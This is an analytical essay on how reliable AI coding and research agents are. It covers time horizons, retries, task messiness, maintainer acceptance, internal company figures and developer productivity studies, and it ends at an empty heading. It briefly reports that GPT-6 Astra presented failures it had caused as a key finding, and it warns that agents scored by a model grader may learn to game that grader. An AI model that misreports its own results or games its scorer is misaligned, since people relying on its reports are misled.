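In both of Ord's models, an agent can fail at any moment during a task. METR's repeated runs show a different pattern. If each attempt at a task near the horizon had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have the same result only 3% of the time. GPT-5's six attempts had the same result on about two thirds of such tasks, and these were split evenly between tasks where every attempt succeeded and tasks where every attempt failed.

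Other agents show this pattern too. When METR ran an agent repeatedly on a task, all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases, according to a finding by Nguyen and Fithian cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). If the runs had been independent, they would have agreed in about 60% of cases.

An agent's success depends heavily on which task it gets, so retrying helps less than its average success rate suggests. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. If it always fails a third of the tasks, always completes another third and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, its average is still 50%, but three attempts produce at least one success only 62.5% of the time.

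This pattern also gives supporters of automation a good argument, because a company that can tell in advance which tasks its agent always solves can let the agent do those with little checking, whatever its average success rate. But six successes in a row are weak evidence of high reliability, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will produce them 53% of the time. The company would need a much longer record on similar tasks to tell a 99% success rate from a 90% one.

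Differences between tasks could also explain why the failure rate seems to fall. If half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of 16 hours, the average success rate is 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 45% at four hours would imply 20% at eight. The failure rate therefore seems to fall with time even though it is constant in every task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that an ordinary horizon curve can't show whether the failure rate falls within each task, because tasks whose failure rates rise as the work goes on can produce the same curve.

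Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. The open model Qwen3-8B had to work through a chain of small sums, each using the previous answer. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause much of the difference.

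These are small models doing artificial sums, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about leading coding agents. But the effect shows that compounding a success rate measured on short tasks can overestimate success on long ones.

### Surges or gradual improvement

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) examines how quickly AI goes from failing at a kind of work to doing it well. In a "crashing wave", AI goes from almost never succeeding at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding within a short time. In a "rising tide", it improves slowly on both short and long tasks.

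Researchers at MIT took more than 6,000 written tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations and had 41 language models attempt them. Workers with experience of each task rated the responses from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the response without edits. Across all models, 60% of responses scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9, which meant the response was better than an average worker's.

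Task length had surprisingly little effect on success. Making a task ten times longer lowered a 60% success rate to about 53%. On METR's tasks, the same change would lower it to 13% if success fell with length as steeply as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or to 28% if it fell as steeply as it did for Opus 4.5.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress is mainly a "rising tide", meaning that success rates improve gradually. From spring 2024 to autumn 2025, the leading models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. At eight to ten percentage points a year, a rise from 20% to 80% would take six to eight years. Progress on METR's software tasks looks more like a wave, with success rates rising much faster. The same two curves and a 3.6-month doubling time imply that the success rate on a task of fixed length rises from 20% to 80% in one to two years.

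The MIT data also show that a doubling time can be a misleading measure of reliability. The length of task that the models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend, but the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both can be true because the success rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer that a small rise in it lets models do much longer tasks at the same success rate as before. If the failure rate kept halving at that pace, raising the success rate on 1.5-hour tasks from 70% to 99% would take 11 to 14 years.

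The MIT result is too pessimistic as a forecast for coding. The study covers written responses in nearly every occupation, and experienced workers may disagree about what a manager would accept. A coding agent, by contrast, can run its code and see whether it fails. On SWE-bench Verified, the failure rate halved about every six months from late 2024 to spring 2026, although contamination may account for part of the improvement. The MIT result is a better guide to engineers' written work that other people judge, such as plans and design documents.

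### What another nine costs

Going from 90% to 99% reliability means making a tenth as many errors. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026), Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, argues from experience with high-integrity software that this step is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard again. Beyond some point, preventing another error costs more than it saves, so he suspects that the most economical arrangement will keep a person involved.

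Gorman offers no measurements of agents, and progress could still be fast even if each nine of reliability is as hard to reach as the last. In Ord's model, each nine takes the same amount of time, which is only a year at the recent doubling rate. At the rate in the MIT study, each would take seven to nine years. A forecast depends more on how fast failures fall than on the number of nines.

Supporters can also reply that an agent doesn't need to get every step right the first time, because it can test its work and repair what it finds. Gorman's own account allows for this. If the agent gets a step right with probability *C*, and catches and repairs an error with probability *P*, the step ends well with probability

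*C* + (1 − *C*)*P*.

With *C* at 99% and *P* at 90%, this comes to 99.9%. Over 100 steps, the success rate rises from 37% to 90%, even though the model's first attempts are no better. Thousands of agents could work for days on the Navier–Stokes problem without their errors ruining the result because *P* is practically 100% for an invalid step in a Lean proof.

In 2025 Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fit agents' results well, and he took this as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but his formula gives 0.4%). However, combining people of different abilities makes the success rate fall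 more slowly as tasks get longer, just as combining easy and hard tasks does, so the comparison is weak evidence about recovery.

The reply works best for errors that a test can reveal. If the finance department wants a shop's discounts applied before tax but an agent applies them after, the agent will probably write the same mistake into its tests. The code then passes, and *P* for that error is close to zero. Agents fail some tasks on every run, which suggests that many of their errors are of this kind, although those failures can also come from a missing skill or a broken task. A second agent running the same model may well make the same mistake, so the check has to use new information, such as a customer's complaint or advice from an engineer who knows the business.

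### How reliable different software has to be

Whether a company should skip review depends on what a failure costs. If reviewing a change costs *c* and an undetected failure costs *L*, the company saves money by skipping review when the agent's success rate is above 1 − *c*/*L*. The table assumes that a review costs £50 and catches every fault. It uses invented but plausible failure costs and Ord's original formula with a 16-hour horizon.

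| Software | Cost of a failure | Success rate needed | Longest task without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script for one analyst | £250 | 80% | 5 hours |
| An internal reporting tool | £5,000 | 99% | 14 minutes |
| An online shop's checkout | £50,000 | 99.9% | 83 seconds |
| Control software for a medical device | £50 million | 99.9999% | Under a tenth of a second |

The same agent could therefore replace most of the checking on small scripts but almost none on a checkout page. No sensible company would rely on a single engineer to be 99.9999% reliable either. Gorman thinks even 99.9% per step is far better than most development teams have ever achieved. Makers of medical devices rely on a process in which separate people and tools check the work. An agent could write much of the code within such a process long before anyone let it work alone.

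Companies can also lower the requirement by making failures cheaper. If the shop shows a new checkout page to 1% of its customers first and can switch back within minutes, a failure might cost £500 instead of £50,000, and the required success rate drops from 99.9% to 90%. This works for faults that show up quickly, such as a button that doesn't respond, but not for a change that slowly leaks customers' data, because switching back can't recover what leaked before anyone noticed.

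## Work without clear instructions or automatic tests

An agent can fix an error only if something reveals it. In most of the successes so far, a test or proof checker revealed errors, and the agent had a written description of the goal. Engineers also do a lot of work that has no such check or description.

### What makes a task messy

Suppose the manager of an online shop tells an engineer that customers find the site's search "annoying" and asks her to fix it. She first has to find out what annoys them, which could be slow pages, poor handling of spelling mistakes or results full of out-of-stock products. No test can show when the search has stopped being annoying. A colleague may also be rewriting the product database at the same time. If she shrinks the search index to speed up searches, she may break a report that the marketing team relies on.

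METR turned this idea into a score in its original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers rated METR's longer tasks on 16 properties that make work messy. For example, a task gets a point if its surroundings change while the agent works, if a mistake is hard to undo, or if the description doesn't explain how METR will score the result. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above eight, half the maximum. The researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

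Agents did worse on the messier tasks, even after METR allowed for length. Each extra property lowered the success rate by roughly 8%.

Training gives one reason to expect agents to do worse at work without clear instructions or automatic tests. If reinforcement learning scores only whether the tests pass, it doesn't reward an agent for writing code that colleagues can follow or for noticing that the request itself is a mistake. If nobody answers questions during training, the agent may even learn bad habits, such as guessing when the instructions are incomplete. But an agent that learns to trace faults through a large code base can use that skill on messy work too, though how much carries over has to be measured.

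### When maintainers judge the code

The simplest way to measure it is to ask an expert whether they would accept code that passes its tests. METR calls this holistic scoring.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, 15 of them from one project with eight million lines of code. The issues came from METR's experiment on how AI affects experienced developers, so METR knew that the projects' own maintainers had needed 20 minutes to four hours for each, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR also built a working environment for each issue so that the agent would not fail just because it couldn't run the code.

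The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. None of its changes could be merged as written. Even those that passed lacked things the projects require, such as new tests, documentation and the right formatting. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to bring a passing change up to standard, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task.

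With only 18 tasks, a score of zero doesn't show that the agent can never produce a mergeable change. An agent that succeeded one time in ten would still fail all 18 tasks 15% of the time. The repair time is more informative, because it suggests that the agent had done most of the work but left out the part that the tests didn't check.

METR's larger study, from March 2026, used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real issues on which the best models now score over 90%. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They said whether they would merge each change and, if not, why. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, citing poor code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions.

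Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, which would give an agent with a 34% acceptance rate an adjusted score of 50%. The agents' adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the tests.

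If the same proportion applied to Claude Mythos Preview, its 93.9% would fall to about 47%. That figure is unreliable, though, because the study covers older agents and newer ones may write better code. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer whose change breaks a naming convention can fix it after a reviewer comments. For this reason, METR says the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

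Both studies concern the mildest kind of messy work. Someone had already decided what the software should do, and most of the requirements the agents missed were written down in the project or visible in its existing code. A company can put such requirements in the agent's instructions or turn them into automatic checks. It would be much harder to write instructions or checks for choosing between two research plans.

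### Tasks that call for judgment

In its November 2026 update, METR added harder tasks of this kind. Kinniment and colleagues chose work that matters for automating AI research. In one task, a model had to design a new evaluation of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, and the models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both descriptions can be true only if an evaluation can clear METR's bar without being useful. In a second task, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

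Epoch AI tested six models on work closer to an ordinary office job. It gave them 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and marked the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

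The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that could be run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. No test would have caught this, because the code ran exactly as written, but a colleague who knew what the experiment was for would have seen the mistake at once.

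The six models that fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November trial included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability.

A model that scores 65% may rarely produce acceptable work, yet may be close to doing so often. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 65%. It would meet all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). At 93% per requirement, it would meet all ten about half the time. A model could therefore improve steadily for a year or two while Epoch kept rejecting its work, and then begin to pass quite suddenly. Epoch has already seen this with one task. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch partly automated that step and removed it from the test. Because tasks are removed once a model can do them, the remaining ones will always make AI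 look less capable than it is across the whole job.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that tested whether agents can decide what to try next. With a budget of thousands of dollars, the agents had to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results.

In open-ended research, people often can't tell at first whether an idea has worked, and they may have to backtrack or try something unconventional. Software design has the same difficulty. For example, a team can measure whether a new database is faster only after spending weeks moving to it.

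### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

All these tests are small, and researchers chose the tasks. AI companies have a much larger sample, because their employees hand work to agents all day. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often agents complete employees' research tasks without human intervention. The table takes the success rates from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The two horizons are calculated from these rates using the type of curve METR uses, assuming that the two groups of tasks are 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

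| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Recent models have a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, roughly 18 times the October figure. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

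Naam calculates a larger gap at 80% success, with a benchmark horizon 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. He also compares the internal horizons with the best benchmark horizon he estimates for 1 September, 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

The OpenAI figure is reasonably well supported. The company's published success rates imply about 16 minutes, although that number is extrapolated from much longer tasks. The nine-minute figure for Google comes from Naam's reading of the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document released with the model.

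The benchmark side of the ratio is also an estimate, because Naam infers each model's METR horizon from its score on Epoch's capability index instead of using METR's own measurements. If the smaller ratio is also based on OpenAI's 12 minutes, the matching benchmark horizon is 33 × 12 minutes, or 6.6 hours. That is plausible, since a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of six hours on Hamilton's curve for AI agents.

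The two numbers are far apart, but dividing one by the other assumes that METR and OpenAI count hours the same way, and they probably don't. METR times people who are new to a project. In its original paper, they took five to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers to fix issues in the code. If OpenAI's hours are for researchers working on code they know, a task that OpenAI counts as one hour could count as five or more on METR's scale. That difference alone would reduce a ratio of 33 to between about two and seven.

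The ratio also assumes that an agent could have succeeded at every task. METR checks that its tasks are possible, but researchers ask agents to try ideas that may not work. If nobody could have completed 15% of the tasks OpenAI's employees delegated, the October success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the implied 80% horizon would double to about 34 minutes. The 80% horizon is especially sensitive to impossible tasks because it allows only a 20% failure rate, and a few such tasks account for most of that.

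The ratio of 33 is therefore a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours in the office, though it is weak evidence that agents are 33 times worse at real work than benchmarks suggest. A company deciding which tasks to hand over to agents needs the internal figure, whatever the reasons for the gap, because its own engineers also know their code and sometimes ask for things that can't be done.

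In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the October curve from the internal figures to a task of three working days gives a success rate of about 17%. The rate should be higher than that average for well-defined tasks, but a manager would still expect to check an intern's work closely.

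Success rates also differ widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Inference code is fairly easy to test, since it should produce the right output quickly. A good automatic check evidently isn't enough for agents to succeed when the code is complicated.

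### Missing practice

One explanation for the gap is that agents have never practised messy work. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this argument. It was written for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which are simulated workplaces where AI models attempt tasks and receive scores. Erdil and colleagues compare this to training GPT-4 on all the digital text that existed in 1980. The method would have been sound, but there would have been far too little data.

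The training environments of 2025 were crude. Erdil and colleagues compare them to learning software engineering without internet access, with a chat program that can't search old messages, and without ever working with more than two people at once. A model trained in such an environment becomes very good at the tasks it contains but doesn't generalise well beyond them. They expect richer and more varied environments to produce more general skill, much as a broader range of text did for language models. They plan to train the model first on records of professionals at work, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from the reinforcement learning that follows.

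Scoring is the weak point, as Erdil and colleagues admit. It is easy to check whether a change passes a good set of tests, but much harder to judge how well an agent served a customer who didn't know exactly what they wanted, or whether it avoided a decision that the team can't later reverse. Better simulations don't remove this difficulty. A developer could have experts grade the work, but that is slow and expensive. If another model grades it instead, the agent may learn to produce whatever that model scores highly. METR's finding that models judge philosophical arguments less well than people is a small reason to worry about using a model as the grader.

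Mechanize sells the solution it recommends, so it has an interest in this explanation of the problem. Even so, Erdil and colleagues think that although AI may automate some parts of software engineering very early, it may not automate the whole profession until surprisingly late, after a large share of other office work.

### Why a project is more than its tasks

Steve Newman, a co-creator of the program that became Google Docs, thinks that more practice on tasks would not replace what an engineer learns over a large project. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, he argues that an engineer who finishes one part understands the problem a little better and may have found a trick for testing that kind of operation. After 20 such lessons, she may rethink the whole design. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, these lessons don't accumulate.

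Newman compares two projects of his own. He and two friends built the first version of Google Docs, then called Writely, in about four months, roughly one person-year of work. It was difficult, but they could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they arose. His next company, Scalyr, spent ten years and about 100 person-years building a system that searched huge amounts of log data across thousands of servers. Fixing faults one at a time would have been hopeless there, so engineers had to look at a month of failures, spot a pattern and find one safe change that would prevent all failures of that kind. When Scalyr lost its largest customer, the team spent months working out a new strategy and then years rebuilding the system around it.

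The habits that worked for Writely would often have been harmful at Scalyr. Newman therefore argues that an AI system able to do a month's work couldn't do a project of any size just by applying the same skills repeatedly. He thinks AI won't have automated software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years.

When Newman wrote, the horizon was about two hours. Reaching 100 person-years from there would take about 16 doublings, or until about 2035 at seven months per doubling. The horizon has grown quickly since then. From 40 hours, 12.3 doublings remain, which would take until mid-2030 at the recent rate of one every 3.6 months, or until early 2034 at the old rate of one every seven months. Newman called such estimates a "slender reed" because they rest on one graph. They also cover only tasks that can be scored automatically, and they require only a 50% success rate.

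His threshold may be too high. A language-model researcher who commented on the essay pointed out that most research projects at AI companies take three or four months, and few take longer than nine. Plenty of useful software is no bigger than Writely. Some of the 100 person-years at Scalyr also went into keeping dozens of people informed, which may take agents less work. The Fermat project is the best evidence of this, because its agents coordinated through a shared map. But the agents' final goal never changed, whereas Scalyr's engineers had to notice that their original goal was wrong.

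Mechanize and Newman disagree about what would happen if companies built much better environments. Mechanize expects performance on messy tasks to jump, and skill at month-long projects to spread to longer ones. Newman expects each larger scale to bring new difficulties, which agents could learn to manage only by working through long projects. An environment that simulates ten years of a company's life, with customers who leave halfway through, would be very hard to build, and each attempt would take a long time to run. Newman's argument therefore partly explains why Mechanize's remedy may be slow.

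### Whether the gap is closing

Supporters of rapid automation reply, correctly, that AI is also improving at messy work. METR's original paper already contained some evidence of this, as success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and tidier halves of its tasks. In the year to November 2026, models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, and nearly tripled it on longer ones.

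The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so part of OpenAI's improvement may come from employees getting better at choosing what to delegate. But if employees responded to better agents by giving them harder work, the results could understate how much the agents improved.

The gap may not be closing even though the success rate is rising, because benchmark performance is rising too. OpenAI's figures imply that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while METR reports a doubling every 3.6 months. At 80% success, the internal horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. Naam also finds that the gap at 80% widened between June and October. In the study of SWE-bench solutions, the share that maintainers would merge grew about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, though METR considers that result only suggestive.

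Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a likely reason. The three measures on which Epoch found faster progress all focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

AI performance on delegated work was about 13 months behind METR's benchmark in March 2026 and 14 to 18 months behind in October. In March, OpenAI's agents had an implied 50% horizon of 51 minutes on delegated work, slightly less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had on METR's tasks in February 2025. The October figure was 2 hours 13 minutes, close to what o3 reached on METR's revised tasks in April 2025, or GPT-5 on the original ones in August 2025. At 80% success, the delay in October was about 20 months.

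On this evidence, the gap isn't closing and may be growing slowly. Yet a delay of 14 to 18 months is much less discouraging than a ratio of 33. If the delay stayed the same, agents would start completing half of the week-long tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate sometime between January and May 2028. Two months of data from one company can't show that it will, and those researchers still choose which tasks to delegate. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to verify.

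## Effects measured among working developers

An engineer whose agent completes half of the tasks she gives it may not finish her work any sooner. She has to write the instructions, read the results and repair the failures, and the agent's success rate doesn't count that time. To account for it, researchers compare the work developers do with and without AI, or with a stronger and a weaker model. A person directs the AI in all these comparisons, so they are direct evidence of how much AI speeds engineers up, but only indirect evidence of when it could work without them.

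### Slower with AI, and convinced of the opposite

METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they already planned to do. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

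The tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

This result is valuable because tasks were assigned at random. Harder tasks were no more likely to end up in one group than the other, so AI itself very probably caused the delay. But the result applies to developers who knew their code extremely well and used models that are now far out of date. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent a lot of time reading code that they then threw away.

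The developers were experts judging their own work, yet what they believed differed from what METR measured by 39 percentage points. That gap may matter more today than the slowdown. A developer who reports that AI has doubled her output could be right, but her report alone is weak evidence.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By February 2026 it had lost confidence in the method. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The table gives the raw results that METR (2026) published, with each change in time converted to a speedup. A speedup below 1 means AI slowed the developers down.

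| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Ten returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. The evidence that something changed between the trials is stronger than the evidence that AI now helps. If we treat the first two estimates as independent, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is statistically significant, although the comparison is rough because six of the original developers didn't return.

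The trial's main problem was that it missed the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers refused to take part. Among those who agreed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

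A few missing tasks of that kind can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the first nine, the trial will show a 10% saving. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts her time from 65 hours to 42.5, a 35% saving.

METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Some participants didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others started an agent and worked on something unrelated while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken. Some developers also said that whether they could use AI affected the quality of their work, such as the code itself or the amount of testing and documentation.

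METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger it has become. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more confidently that the data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". The intervals alone don't establish that conclusion, which also depends on the argument about missing tasks and on METR's interviews with developers. The 2025 trial is a reason to be careful with the interviews.

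METR has considered several replacements for the trial, and each has a drawback. If each developer is assigned to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, nobody can hold back particular tasks, but even more people will refuse to take part. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade them. Surveys reach far more people but rely on respondents' own estimates. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its research notes, includes a study of 5,305 transcripts of staff members' sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Transcripts can give an upper limit on the time saved, because they show everything an agent did, including work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

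That last difficulty affects nearly every measure of speed. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) therefore asks about speed separately from value, meaning what a developer's team or managers would find worthwhile. If an engineer uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, her speedup on that task is tenfold. But if she would never have spent more than two hours on it, the agent has saved her only one hour of work that mattered.

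### Experiments inside large companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined randomized experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The experiments included 4,867 developers in all, far more than METR's trial. Randomly chosen developers got access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. Those who used it completed about 26% more pull requests, with a confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%, and less experienced developers gained the most.

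This 26% increase and METR's 19% slowdown can both be right. Cui and colleagues counted finished pull requests across a workforce that included many junior staff, while METR timed experts on code they had often written themselves. Neither study involved an agent that could work on a whole task by itself for hours.

People in large trials often ignore the tool they receive. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, points out that at one company in these experiments, only 44% of the developers who were given the tool adopted it in the first 29 weeks. If the whole group's output rose by 10% and the tool did nothing for people who never used it, the rise among users would be 10/0.44, or about 23%. The uncertainty must also be divided by 0.44, which is one reason an experiment with thousands of people can still produce such a wide interval.

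Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) study Microsoft's early-2026 rollout of two more recent tools, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, which are agents that developers run from the command line. Like Cui and colleagues, they measure output in pull requests and compare having the tool with not having it. A rollout covers real work at a scale that METR couldn't match. Its weakness is that people often choose when to start using a new tool. An engineer may first try an agent in a week when she has a large, routine migration to do, and her output would have jumped that week anyway.

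Counting pull requests has its own drawback, because agents make them easy to produce. A team that splits its work into smaller changes will appear more productive even if customers get nothing extra. Lines of code have the same drawback, since agents increased them far more than they increased releases on GitHub.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT took the tool away from all developers there at once, which avoided the problem of developers choosing for themselves whether to use it. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared them with developers elsewhere in Europe and found no change in the overall output of experienced developers in Italy. The ban applied to a chatbot, though, and came three years before today's agents.

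Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest coding models, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive forced it to withdraw the model from all customers, and access returned on 1 July. In the meantime, most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

Hua used public pull requests on GitHub to see what this did to their work. Claude Code can add a line that names the model it used, and Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The main measure was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

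The method, called difference-in-differences, separates the effect of the model from whatever else was happening in those weeks. Suppose the merge rate of Fable 5 users fell from 93% to 91% when they lost the model, and the control group's fell from 92% to 91% over the same days. The method would attribute one point of the Fable 5 users' two-point drop to losing the model, because the control group's rate also fell by one point. Hua's version also compares each developer with their own average, and it combines the loss of the model in June with its return in July.

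Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also found that the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) among 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of five upgrades during 2026. Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). None of these differences is statistically significant, even though the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro wherever Anthropic had published both scores.

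### Why the merge rate could hardly rise

The title of Hua's paper claims that better models "did not get more work done". The data support a much weaker conclusion, mainly because developers were already merging almost all their pull requests. In the week before an upgrade, those about to switch merged 94.5% of their pull requests within seven days. Even a perfect model could not have raised the rate for the 83.8% of these developers who merged all of theirs.

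Fable 5 users had slightly more room for improvement. During the suspension, 8.2% of all their pull requests were still unmerged after a week. If the true effect were 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, Fable 5 would have prevented about half of those failures. Because the result is consistent with both no effect and an effect that large, it isn't good evidence of no effect.

Hua's own check shows how noisy the comparison is. Nobody had Fable 5 in the weeks before its release or during its suspension, so the estimated difference between those two periods should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), larger in size than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

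A merge also means less here than it does in a company with strict review. Hua examined 2,019 of the pull requests and found that 95% were merged by the developer who opened them and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical pull request was open for less than half an hour. For these developers, a merge mostly shows that they considered the work finished. The merge rate would have been the same if Fable 5 had let someone finish the same change in half the time or write it more cleanly.

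Fable 5 users also didn't use it for every pull request. It appeared in 82% of their Claude-labelled pull requests in the first three days but only 27% after access returned, partly because Anthropic limited its use until 7 July. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to 2.7 points for a pull request that used the model, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

Still, the ceiling doesn't explain all of Hua's findings. About three quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, so that share had room to rise, but it didn't. Pull requests from newer models failed automated checks about as often as those from older models. Fable 5 users opened 4.8 pull requests per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, which suggests that they hadn't lost an essential tool.

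Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. The descriptions of their pull requests support this, since they didn't get longer or mention more files after an upgrade. If that is right, a better model helps only once people learn to give it harder work, and a comparison of the week before an upgrade with the week after comes too early to show the benefit.

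Small gains can also add up over a series of upgrades. Anthropic released five new versions of Opus between February and September 2026. If each one raised a developer's weekly merges by Hua's central estimate of 2.4%, the total gain would be about 13%. At the upper limit of 10.2%, it would be about 63%. Given Hua's data, a large jump from any one upgrade is therefore unlikely, but a substantial gain over the year is possible.

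### One task with two models

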